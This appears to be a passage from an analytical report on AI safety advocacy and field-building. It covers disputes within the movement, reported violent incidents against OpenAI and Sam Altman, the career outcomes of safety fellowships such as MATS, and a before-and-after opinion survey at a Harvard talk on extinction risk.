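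Outreach probably had more effect on how the industry attacks its critics. Campaigners' most alarming statements are easy to quote, and a paid video gives opponents a funder to name. The conflict also affects people outside it. Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit working on fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, which she thinks makes it harder for policymakers to deal with AI's present effects on civil rights.

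### Violent language and the lockdown at OpenAI

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. Just over two weeks later it parted ways with him over podcast clips in which he described burning down AI companies' labs as the "proper reaction" to their race. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman told Transformer he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down once it learned of the danger. He now runs two organisations that try to warn ordinary people about AI.

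Nobody has connected his remark to any act of violence. But his job was to represent the center in public, and within three weeks his words had become a liability.

The second case involved Stop AI, a group formed in 2024 that wants to ban artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, one of its leaders said that a co-founder, Sam Kirchner, had punched him during a disagreement. The group expelled Kirchner. On the morning of 21 November, members found his home unlocked and Kirchner gone, and they warned the police and the big AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day.

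Early news reports described a threat from an activist, but Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. No attack on the offices followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Activists gave the warning themselves, though it somewhat damaged their group's reputation.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters.

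The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to California to kill Altman, threw the firebomb, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors say he was carrying kerosene and a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses.

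He faces two federal charges, one of which carries five to 20 years in prison. According to Courthouse News, he also faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. They suspected she might have helped him.

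His lawyer has called the case "a property crime at best" and says he was suffering from acute psychosis. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not seeking this for the time being. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

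Moreno-Gama had also discussed AI risk online. He joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In one, which Fortune (2026) dates to 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack "unequivocally" and said none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the group, attended no events and joined no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is routine after a ban, until others realised that investigators might need them.

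Duffy also reports, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*, that Moreno-Gama discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. According to Stop AI, Moreno-Gama also asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told it would.

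### Did warnings about AI cause the attack?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures quickly accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". His colleague Jason Wolfe objected to treating all critics as "doomers" who shouldn't express their concerns, but viewed Lehane's remarks more favourably after reading them in full.

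To show that a message caused an act, an investigator would have to show that the person wouldn't have done it, or anything like it, without the message. Useful evidence would include what the person believed before encountering the message, what they wrote soon afterwards, and where they got the idea of using violence. If the prosecutors' account of the document is correct, the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman at least gave fear of AI as his reason. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* also reports that his posts became more urgent over time, and a Substack account in his name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

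The evidence against any particular speaker or group is much weaker. Moreno-Gama may have joined PauseAI's server because he was already afraid. Several people who run AI companies have said that AI might kill everyone, so he could have got the idea from them. The remark about "Luigi-ing" suggests that his model for violence was a killing unrelated to AI. His parents say he had recently developed mental health problems, and someone in a psychotic state may fixate on any frightening subject they come across.

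Counting attacks won't settle the question soon either. Suppose 100 million people hear a warning, and without it they would commit an average of one attack a year on people in the AI industry. If the warning doubled the rate, they would commit an average of two. But if it had no effect, there would still be two or more attacks in 26% of years. Researchers would need many years of records to detect the doubling, and they would still have to rule out other causes, such as anger about jobs.

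There are signs of such causes. Three days before the firebombing of Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had been approved in his district. Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

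PauseAI argues that frightened people are less dangerous when they have a peaceful group to join, because the alternative is desperate individuals acting alone. The known facts don't settle this. Moreno-Gama had access to such a group for two years, but he only chatted on its server. If the charges are true, Stop AI's rule against violent talk seems to have kept that talk off its forum without changing Moreno-Gama's mind.

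It is also unclear how much the attack damaged the movement. Advocacy groups condemned it at once, but many people on social media cheered. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical wing and that violent outbursts can make moderates more credible. He thought the movement as a whole was gaining visibility and leverage. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, feared that more violence would make a peaceful movement look dangerous.

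### Leicht's case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, had predicted some of these problems in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He believes a popular movement is likely to do more harm than good, even for people who care only about safety. He observes that complicated arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn a large following, and concludes that to grow, a movement must appeal to people worried about other things, such as jobs, inequality or the environment.

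The first difficulty is that such a movement needs a stable demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Members commit to something specific and judge success by whether they get it, so changing the demand can feel like betrayal. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have been asking for something unworkable two years later. Leicht contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one simple goal.

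AI safety also lacks a visible measure of progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling, so AI safety leaders who want to change policy would have trouble showing their members why, and the movement could drift or get stuck on an old demand.

Other causes can capture a campaign more easily if most of its members joined because they distrust big technology companies. Those members may prefer a popular law on data centres to an obscure one on testing AI models. A politician could then pass the popular law, take credit for regulating AI and leave the dangerous systems unregulated.

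Leicht also worries about astroturfing, the presentation of a funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. He thinks the attempt to block state AI laws failed in 2025 partly because senators believed the opposition was genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 angry callers mainly as a sign of what millions of others think. If the callers turn out to belong to a movement that AI safety donors built, their calls are no longer good evidence of wider opinion. Opponents could then dismiss even the support that would have existed without the campaign.

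His last objection concerns the radical flank effect, the help or harm that a movement's extreme members do to its moderate ones. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that the public would see them that way in AI safety, where protest groups and policy organisations may share donors and most people know little about either. He therefore thinks a bad protest would hurt the experts whom officials currently trust.

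Instead, he recommends narrow groups that can honestly speak for a particular set of people. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could represent workers or artists. They would have less reason to drift, and their mistakes would do less damage to AI safety organisations.

### The reply from McCoy, Sherman and Singh

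Alex McCoy, who organises the left wing of a coalition called Humans First, calls Leicht's position "anti-politics". He says Congress is going to pass laws on AI regardless, and the groups that take part with organised supporters will shape them. He argues that the AI safety community can't match the industry's money, so it needs allies with power of their own. McCoy sees job losses and surveillance as results of the same problem that worries people concerned about extinction, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gaining enormous power.

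Sherman, whose main concern is still extinction, similarly thinks campaigners have to raise it through "side roads" such as parents' worries about their children or a town's objections to a data centre. Singh, who grew up in India, objects to how few people the field includes. He says his parents can follow the argument about catastrophic risk when someone explains it plainly. He also complains that people in AI safety rarely try anything without "absolute concrete proof" that it works, which makes it hard to start new kinds of outreach.

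Much of this disagreement is over how likely a narrow law is to pass and how likely measures against catastrophic risk are to survive in a broader one. Suppose a law that deals only with catastrophic risk has a 5% chance of passing, while a broader law backed by a large coalition has a 30% chance. The coalition is the better route if the measures against catastrophic risk have more than a one-in-six chance of surviving in the broader law. Leicht expects the other causes to push them out. McCoy thinks the narrow law has almost no chance without allies, in which case the coalition would be the better route even if the measures were unlikely to survive. This comparison ignores any harm the broader law might do.

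An alliance has already formed around fairly general aims. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, Sanders and labour unions have all endorsed a declaration of AI priorities that includes "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding AI companies accountable. This supports McCoy's belief that such people can work together. But Leicht's prediction is still untested, because the signers have not yet had to choose which demand to give up in a negotiation.

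Leicht's argument about changing demands is weaker against PauseAI than against groups that want detailed regulation, because "Stop building more powerful systems" is a simple demand that doesn't depend on last year's technology. PauseAI US welcomes people with any reason to worry about AI, as long as they support its proposed solutions. But a movement devoted to a halt may refuse to support a useful law that falls short of one.

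The astroturfing objection has proved partly right. Andreessen and Sacks use the funding of AI safety groups to discredit them, much as Leicht expected, but there is little sign so far that this has destroyed public support for regulation. Leicht's own example also shows that politicians respond to public anger about AI, which is a reason to want more of that anger.

### What the climate movement can teach

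Both sides use the climate movement as evidence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, thinks it succeeded partly because its groups took different approaches. Some tried to change how everyone thought about the climate, while others lobbied for particular laws, bought shares in energy companies or worked to elect green politicians. They could disagree about much else because they shared the goal of limiting global warming.

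The comparison also supports Leicht's argument. Climate campaigners can point to rising temperatures, but AI safety campaigners have no such measurement. AI's critics, who include screenwriters, people who live near data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence, also want quite different things. Rogers suggests that these groups could meet regularly to find a common aim, though she isn't sure they would find one. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, expects passionate people with a poor understanding of the issues to overwhelm any such alliance, and cites the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example.

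Rogers's strongest example in favour of radical tactics is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the protests, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes. The protests were non-violent, so they offer little evidence about the effects of a firebombing. Rogers thinks violence can bring down a whole movement.

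Transformer, by contrast, notes that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. This is reassuring, but climate change has millions of contributors and gets worse over decades. In warnings about superintelligence, the danger often comes from a handful of named companies and is only a few years away, so an unstable person can more easily imagine that one attack would make a difference.

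Climate campaigning also became a partisan issue in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work in environmental policy, says the AI movement must avoid this "at all costs". Support from both Bannon and Sanders suggests that it has avoided this so far, although the Trump administration's hostility to "doomers" could change that.

### Open division over Anthropic

People in AI safety also disagree about how to treat the AI companies. Anthropic is the hardest case, because its founders promised to be more safety-conscious than their rivals. De Simone told Transformer in late 2025 that some in the field divide the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI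 companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has compared the situation to one in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

The March 2026 march to Anthropic's office, where both Soares and Elmore spoke, made this disagreement public. The demands at such protests have been fairly mild. One is that the heads of AI companies commit to pausing if everyone else does, which a company could accept without falling behind its rivals.

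Anthropic has said that good governance of AI requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. This statement addresses the charge that Anthropic avoids oversight, but not De Simone's charge that the company is taking part in a dangerous race.

The protest makes it hard to believe that the whole movement is working for Anthropic, and Kokotajlo denies that advocates warn about AI to help AI companies. But the super PACs also say that the rules these advocates promote would favour Anthropic. A rule could favour Anthropic even if its supporters didn't intend it to, so this accusation has to be judged separately for each law.

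## Career records: where people go after training programmes

Very few of the people field-building reaches go on to found AI companies or lead protests. Most do something less conspicuous after a course or fellowship, such as taking a research job, starting a doctorate or returning to their old work. Their careers show whether recruitment mainly adds safety researchers or also supplies staff to the companies building stronger AI.

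### What people in the field say influenced them

In a 2023 survey, Coefficient Giving asked people what had led them to their careers. Of the 329 respondents, 60% credited a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. Respondents mentioned university groups and 80,000 Hours most often, followed by effective altruism conferences (38 mentions) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (37).

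Only six survey respondents listed MATS as an influence, and five listed the online version of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Both programmes were fairly new, and the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it is weak evidence about the training programmes that now receive much of Coefficient's money.

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal warns that the figures may be skewed. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and people who knew that Coefficient was asking may have thought first of programmes it funded. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but she doesn't give the corrected figures.

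A larger problem is that the survey missed anyone whom a programme had put off. Suppose a university group persuades 40 students to work on AI safety and puts off 60 others who would have joined later. The field ends up with 20 fewer people than it would have had without the group. But the survey would reach some of the 40, who would praise the group, and none of the 60. Nobody has shown that any group had this effect. To check, someone would have to trace everyone on a group's old attendance lists, including those who came only once.

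Individual careers are also hard to credit to one programme. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about a summer programme, friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group and a call with 80,000 Hours. He still nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but spent a year on three AI safety internships instead. Bergal says she cherry-picked her examples to some extent, so they can't show how often people with similar experiences go into finance.

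### Where MATS alumni went

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes have. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About 35 (49%) had jobs or internships in alignment or control, which aim to make AI systems do what people intend or to contain those that don't. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

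That last figure was slightly too low. A correction to the report lists three alumni who labelled their work as capabilities, two of whom replied after MATS had compiled its statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, and another combined pretraining with alignment work there. The third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve safety. With all three included, about 19 people worked in safety for each one in capabilities, or 12 if independent researchers are excluded.

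These ratios depend on very few people, and about 85 alumni didn't reply. If one in ten of those had gone into capabilities work, that would add eight or nine people to the three known cases. According to an analysis of a later MATS survey, from 2025, engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to respond, so the survey's results should be read as an upper bound.

MATS has since reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded a start-up in those areas. But people can work on AI safety without having a job. MATS followed up participants in a 2024 extension programme and found that 61% were working on safety full time within five months. A third were independent researchers, only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment by December.

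In 2026 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said its long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. That ratio is less flattering to MATS than the 2024 survey, so it is more believable coming from its co-director. He didn't explain how MATS had classified the jobs.

### Records from other programmes

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn to cover a larger set of careers, those of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. It suggests that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. About 4.5% were at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. That is about 18 alumni in AI safety for each one in the second group, although some in that group may have jobs that don't make AI more powerful.

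Clay calls these results directional because he judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and his data covered only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also gives reasons to think the true share staying in the field is below 80%, especially after short or remote programmes. A fellowship that accepts less committed people may keep fewer of them in the field, but it has a better chance of changing what they do.

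Eleven per cent of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards. He finds this inefficient, but a commenter replied that some people may need six months of support instead of three.

BlueDot Impact traced the 342 people who had joined its 2022 alignment course, a less selective programme. It estimated from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted. Two years later it searched for them online, surveyed them, and found 123 working on safety roughly full time. Looking for everyone avoids some of the bias of a voluntary survey. But BlueDot didn't report how many had gone into capabilities work, so its data can't be used to calculate a ratio like Kidd's.

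Other programmes publish much less. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 of them and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs, a research fellowship, states in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term.

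### Whether they would have entered the field anyway

None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. BlueDot's estimate of its own effect is probably the best available. Of the 105 people who moved into safety work after its course, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not otherwise be in the field. It thinks it helped the other 85 to start sooner or do better work.

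If all 20 careers are due to the course, it accounts for 19% of the increase. The course cost about £150,000, at £440 per student, which would be £7,500 for each added career. If it led to only five, each would have cost £30,000, which is still cheap if the careers last and the work is useful.

MATS asked its alumni about research they had published, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. It also found that 30% would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid may also have had no better option. Kidd says many applicants whom MATS rejected, including able engineers and researchers, had no better option.

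Kidd also says MATS mainly tries to speed up careers, rather than recruit people who would otherwise have done something else. One can measure the head start as a fraction of a career. If someone would have spent five years on safety research anyway and MATS lets them start six months earlier, it has added a tenth of a career. The fraction is larger for those who expect AI to take over most research soon, because they expect the career to be shorter.

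If a fellowship's graduate gets a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the employer gains nothing. The field still gains if the other candidate finds different safety work, but not if that person leaves the field. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to examining whether its placements made a difference to employers. It reported 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

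She proposes measuring the effect on applicants by comparing those just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. This would use the scores programmes already have and a check of public records 18 months later. By her count, MATS takes about 60 people at a time, ARENA 30 and LASR 12 to 16, so most programmes would have to combine their data to detect a difference.

Kidd replied that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results, and that the real goal, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed directly. The second point is a good reason not to treat job placements as proof of impact, but it doesn't explain why programmes couldn't at least find out whether they affect placements. The unpublished investigations may help Coefficient, but other donors can't check them.

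### The break-even ratio

A programme that adds many safety researchers could still do net harm if it also adds enough capabilities researchers. In 2023 MATS estimated that 5 to 10 added capabilities researchers would cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation", and that more easy, valuable research remains to be done in safety than in capabilities.

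In 2026 Kidd thought the ratio was probably closer to 100, though he said 10 wasn't crazy. He gave no calculation. The higher figure is more favourable to MATS because, if it is right, a programme could send 100 people into capabilities work for each one it sends into safety and still do no net harm.

One way to get a number of this size is to assume that proportional growth matters most. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, one more person increases the safety field by 0.1% or the capabilities field by 0.01%, so the ratio is 10. But if safety research mainly needs more time, an engineer who shortens that time could do more harm than the percentages suggest.

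With eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, a programme does net harm on this measure only if one capabilities researcher cancels out the work of more than eight safety researchers. The break-even ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would have to be below 1/8, a fortieth of the lowest figure MATS gave.

This gives the programme credit for every career, however. A fuller calculation needs five quantities:

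- *B* is the break-even ratio.
- *s* is the share of alumni's safety work that would not have happened without the programme.
- *c* is the same share for their capabilities work.
- *m* is how many median capabilities researchers it would take to speed up AI as much as one alumnus in a capabilities job.
- *e* is the same number for one alumnus in a safety job, whose research may also improve products.

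The programme then does more good than harm if

8 × *s* × (*B* − *e*) > *c* × *m*.

The table shows how large *B* must be under different assumptions. *c* is 1 throughout, meaning nobody in a capabilities job would have had one without the programme.

| Safety work added (*s*) | Speed-up per capabilities job (*m*) | Speed-up per safety job (*e*) | *B* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
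| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 17.5 |

The programme does good in every row if *B* is 100, but does harm in the last four if *B* is 5. So the conclusion depends much more on how one values different kinds of work than on whether the job ratio is 8 to 1 or 18 to 1.

A value of 20 for *m* may be reasonable, because the median is a poor guide to MATS alumni. Two of the three known capabilities cases worked on pretraining at Anthropic, which has little in common with the "pointless" research that MATS had in mind. But setting *c* at 1 is probably too harsh. In 2023 only 10% of MATS participants were undergraduates. Most were graduate students in technical subjects, and MATS believed they would have worked in AI or machine learning regardless. If *c* is 0.1, the requirement in the fourth row falls from 12.5 to about 1.3.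 If the programme draws someone away from a capabilities career into safety, it adds a safety researcher and removes a capabilities researcher.

The side effects of safety work are harder to estimate. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a 2026 interview with Kidd, describes the line between safety and capabilities work as "blurred". Kidd has acknowledged serious disagreement over whether training models on human feedback was good or bad for safety. Habryka blamed that technique for helping to start a commercial race. One critic of Kidd's ratio worries about research that makes today's models reliable enough to sell but won't keep much more powerful ones safe. If most safety jobs involve such research, *e* could be larger than *B*, and each added safety researcher would then do harm even if no alumni worked on capabilities.

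The harm done by one alumnus who founds a company can also outweigh the good done by all the others. Suppose a programme has 400 alumni, with 320 in safety and 40 in capabilities, and that a fifth of the safety careers and all the capabilities careers would not have happened without it. Suppose also that everyone has a median effect, and that one safety researcher does as much good as *B* capabilities researchers do harm. If *B* is 5, the programme's net benefit equals the harm from 280 capabilities researchers (64 × 5 − 40). One alumnus whose new company speeds up AI as much as those 280 researchers would cancel that benefit. If *B* is 100, the company would have to speed up AI as much as 6,360 researchers.

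If the founder might have started such a company anyway, as Mechanize's founders might have without Epoch, the programme is only partly responsible for it. The same reasoning applies to useful organisations. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and Apollo may well matter more than dozens of ordinary placements. A job count that gives founders and interns the same weight therefore misses much of a programme's effect, good or bad.

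### Too few jobs for graduates

The most visible harm is to people who train for the field and can't find work in it. Technical safety would gain about 160 full-time posts in 2026 at the growth rate found in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), while 2,000 or more people are expected to finish research fellowships.

There are more vacancies than new posts because people also leave. In the three years to March 2026, 80,000 Hours' job board listed 1,571 AI safety and security jobs requiring research skills, about 520 a year. Many jobs are never advertised there. But even if there were twice as many openings as the board listed, there would be about two graduates for each one, and they would also be competing with experienced researchers.

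According to 23 interviews that MATS held with employers, research leads and funders in late 2025, organisations are limited less by money than by a lack of senior researchers who can supervise beginners, so they hire people who need little help. Several also expect AI tools to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

Experienced people face some of the same problems. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. At least three interviewees had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Another went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls the difficulty of matching skilled people to roles an "employment marketplace failure".

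MATS acknowledged the shortage in 2023, but argued that some alumni start organisations that hire others, that new funders would probably arrive, and that people who return to universities or industry may still do useful work or come back later. The first point has held up fairly well, since many alumni have founded start-ups. More funding is also likely now that Anthropic's staff have begun to give away their shares, but funding can't quickly produce supervisors with ten years' experience.

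The shortage could also worsen the job ratio, because machine learning researchers who can't find safety jobs may work on capabilities instead. Suppose 2,000 fellows finish in a year, 500 find safety jobs and a tenth of the rest go into capabilities work. The ratio would fall from eight safety jobs per capabilities job to 3.3. In the table's second row, *B* would then have to exceed 1.5 rather than 0.6. All of Kidd's figures are still well above 1.5, so the shortage probably harms the applicants more than the programmes' overall balance.

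### Deference to mentors

Critics also worry that trainees adopt their mentors' assumptions without examining them, and MATS changed its programme in response. A month into the in-person phase, participants had to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. They heard speakers with opposing opinions, shared housing with people from other research groups, and were told to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors saw the problem. Several changed mentors when their interests diverged from those of their original mentors.

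There is some evidence that alumni also learned from people other than their mentors. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had contributed a significant part or more of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. But peers can share the same mistaken views, and neither figure measures how often alumni rejected a mentor's main assumptions.

The job market gives trainees a strong reason not to tell mentors that their whole research agenda is misguided. The employers MATS interviewed rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a researcher they trust, so a participant who criticises a mentor's agenda this way may lose the most useful reference available. MATS has separate support staff who can help with problems participants wouldn't raise with a mentor, but these staff can't replace that reference.

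Some people think trainees defer too little. One commenter argued in 2023 that beginners go wrong when they learn mainly from other beginners, and that the field needs more mentors willing to teach. This is a fair objection to treating all deference as a fault. A new researcher should probably be readier to accept a mentor's advice on how to run an experiment than the mentor's opinion on which experiments will prevent a catastrophe.

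### Diluted standards

Rapid recruitment could also lower the standard of reasoning in the field. MATS responds that it has become much more selective. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The share of prospective mentors it accepted fell from 100% to 27% for the following winter. Participants' coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements improved.

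The falling acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, because it would also fall if thousands of poor candidates applied. The improved scores are better evidence that technical ability hasn't declined. But the critics worried mainly about judgement, and a good programmer can still accept a bad argument about AI risk.

MATS distinguishes "Connectors", who create new lines of research, from "Iterators", who extend existing ones. The share of strong Connectors among its participants seems to have fallen, although their number has probably grown with the programme. The fall may simply reflect demand from employers, who have mostly wanted Iterators but now expect to need more Connectors as AI does more of the routine experiments.

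MATS is among the most selective programmes, so its record is weak evidence about standards elsewhere. A fair test would compare the quality of arguments across the whole field over time, which nobody seems to have done.

### Pressure on people whose skills fit elsewhere

Career records count a move into AI work as a success and leave out what the person would have achieved otherwise. If someone who was preventing many deaths in public health becomes a mediocre AI researcher, the world may be worse off even though the field has grown. A commenter on Bergal's essay said they had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their background or interests, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should change fields.

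Someone describing Kairos's approach replied that AI safety also needs policy researchers, managers and recruiters, and gave the example of two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The writer agreed that some people shouldn't move into the field. Kairos has tried to word its decision emails so that applicants whose strengths lie elsewhere consider other options, without discouraging capable people who already doubt themselves.

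The shortage of entry-level roles outside research adds to the pressure. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* suggested that organisations are reluctant to hire inexperienced operations staff because bad operations work can damage the organisation, whereas bad research mostly wastes a mentor's time. Someone who would make a good manager may therefore train as a researcher instead.

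A few MATS alumni described doubts or difficulties with their careers in the 2024 survey. One probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job. A third had spent years applying for safety positions, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that their work would make a difference. Most alumni didn't answer the survey, so these individual comments can't show how common such experiences are.

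Rejected applicants often receive advice that doesn't suit them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined rejection letters from 20 organisations and found that almost all encouraged people to apply again. That advice helps someone who narrowly missed a place, but someone who would do better in a different kind of work may lose another year by following it. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, uses seven versions of its rejection letter. It invites overqualified applicants to teach and directs people who chose the wrong subject to a more suitable course.

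## Experiments and polls on what outreach does to opinion

Most people who hear about AI risk never apply for a fellowship, so career records can't show how outreach affected them. Researchers can instead survey these people before and after an event, or show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Several of the harms critics expect from outreach involve public opinion, and researchers have now tested for a few of them.

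### A public talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered the same anonymous questions before and after an event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

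They could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys, about half the audience. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up, and 6 moved down.

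People who knew little about the subject moved the most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. The survey also asked about earlier familiarity only after the talk, so someone who had just learned a lot might decide they had known little before. That would produce some of this pattern by itself.

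After the event, 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 93%, a difference of two people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

The audience was unusual from the start. In 2023 the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question, though that question didn't include the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies. About 70% of American voters agreed with the "global priority" statement in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. People who attend a talk with that title are probably easier to persuade than people who would never go.

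The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of listening to a speaker who obviously hoped for higher estimates. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Missing answers are a smaller problem. Forty people completed only the first survey, and their estimates would have had to fall by an average of 14 points to cancel the rise among the other 89. No one was surveyed again later, so the study can't show how long the change lasted.

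### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a narrower claim by the House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

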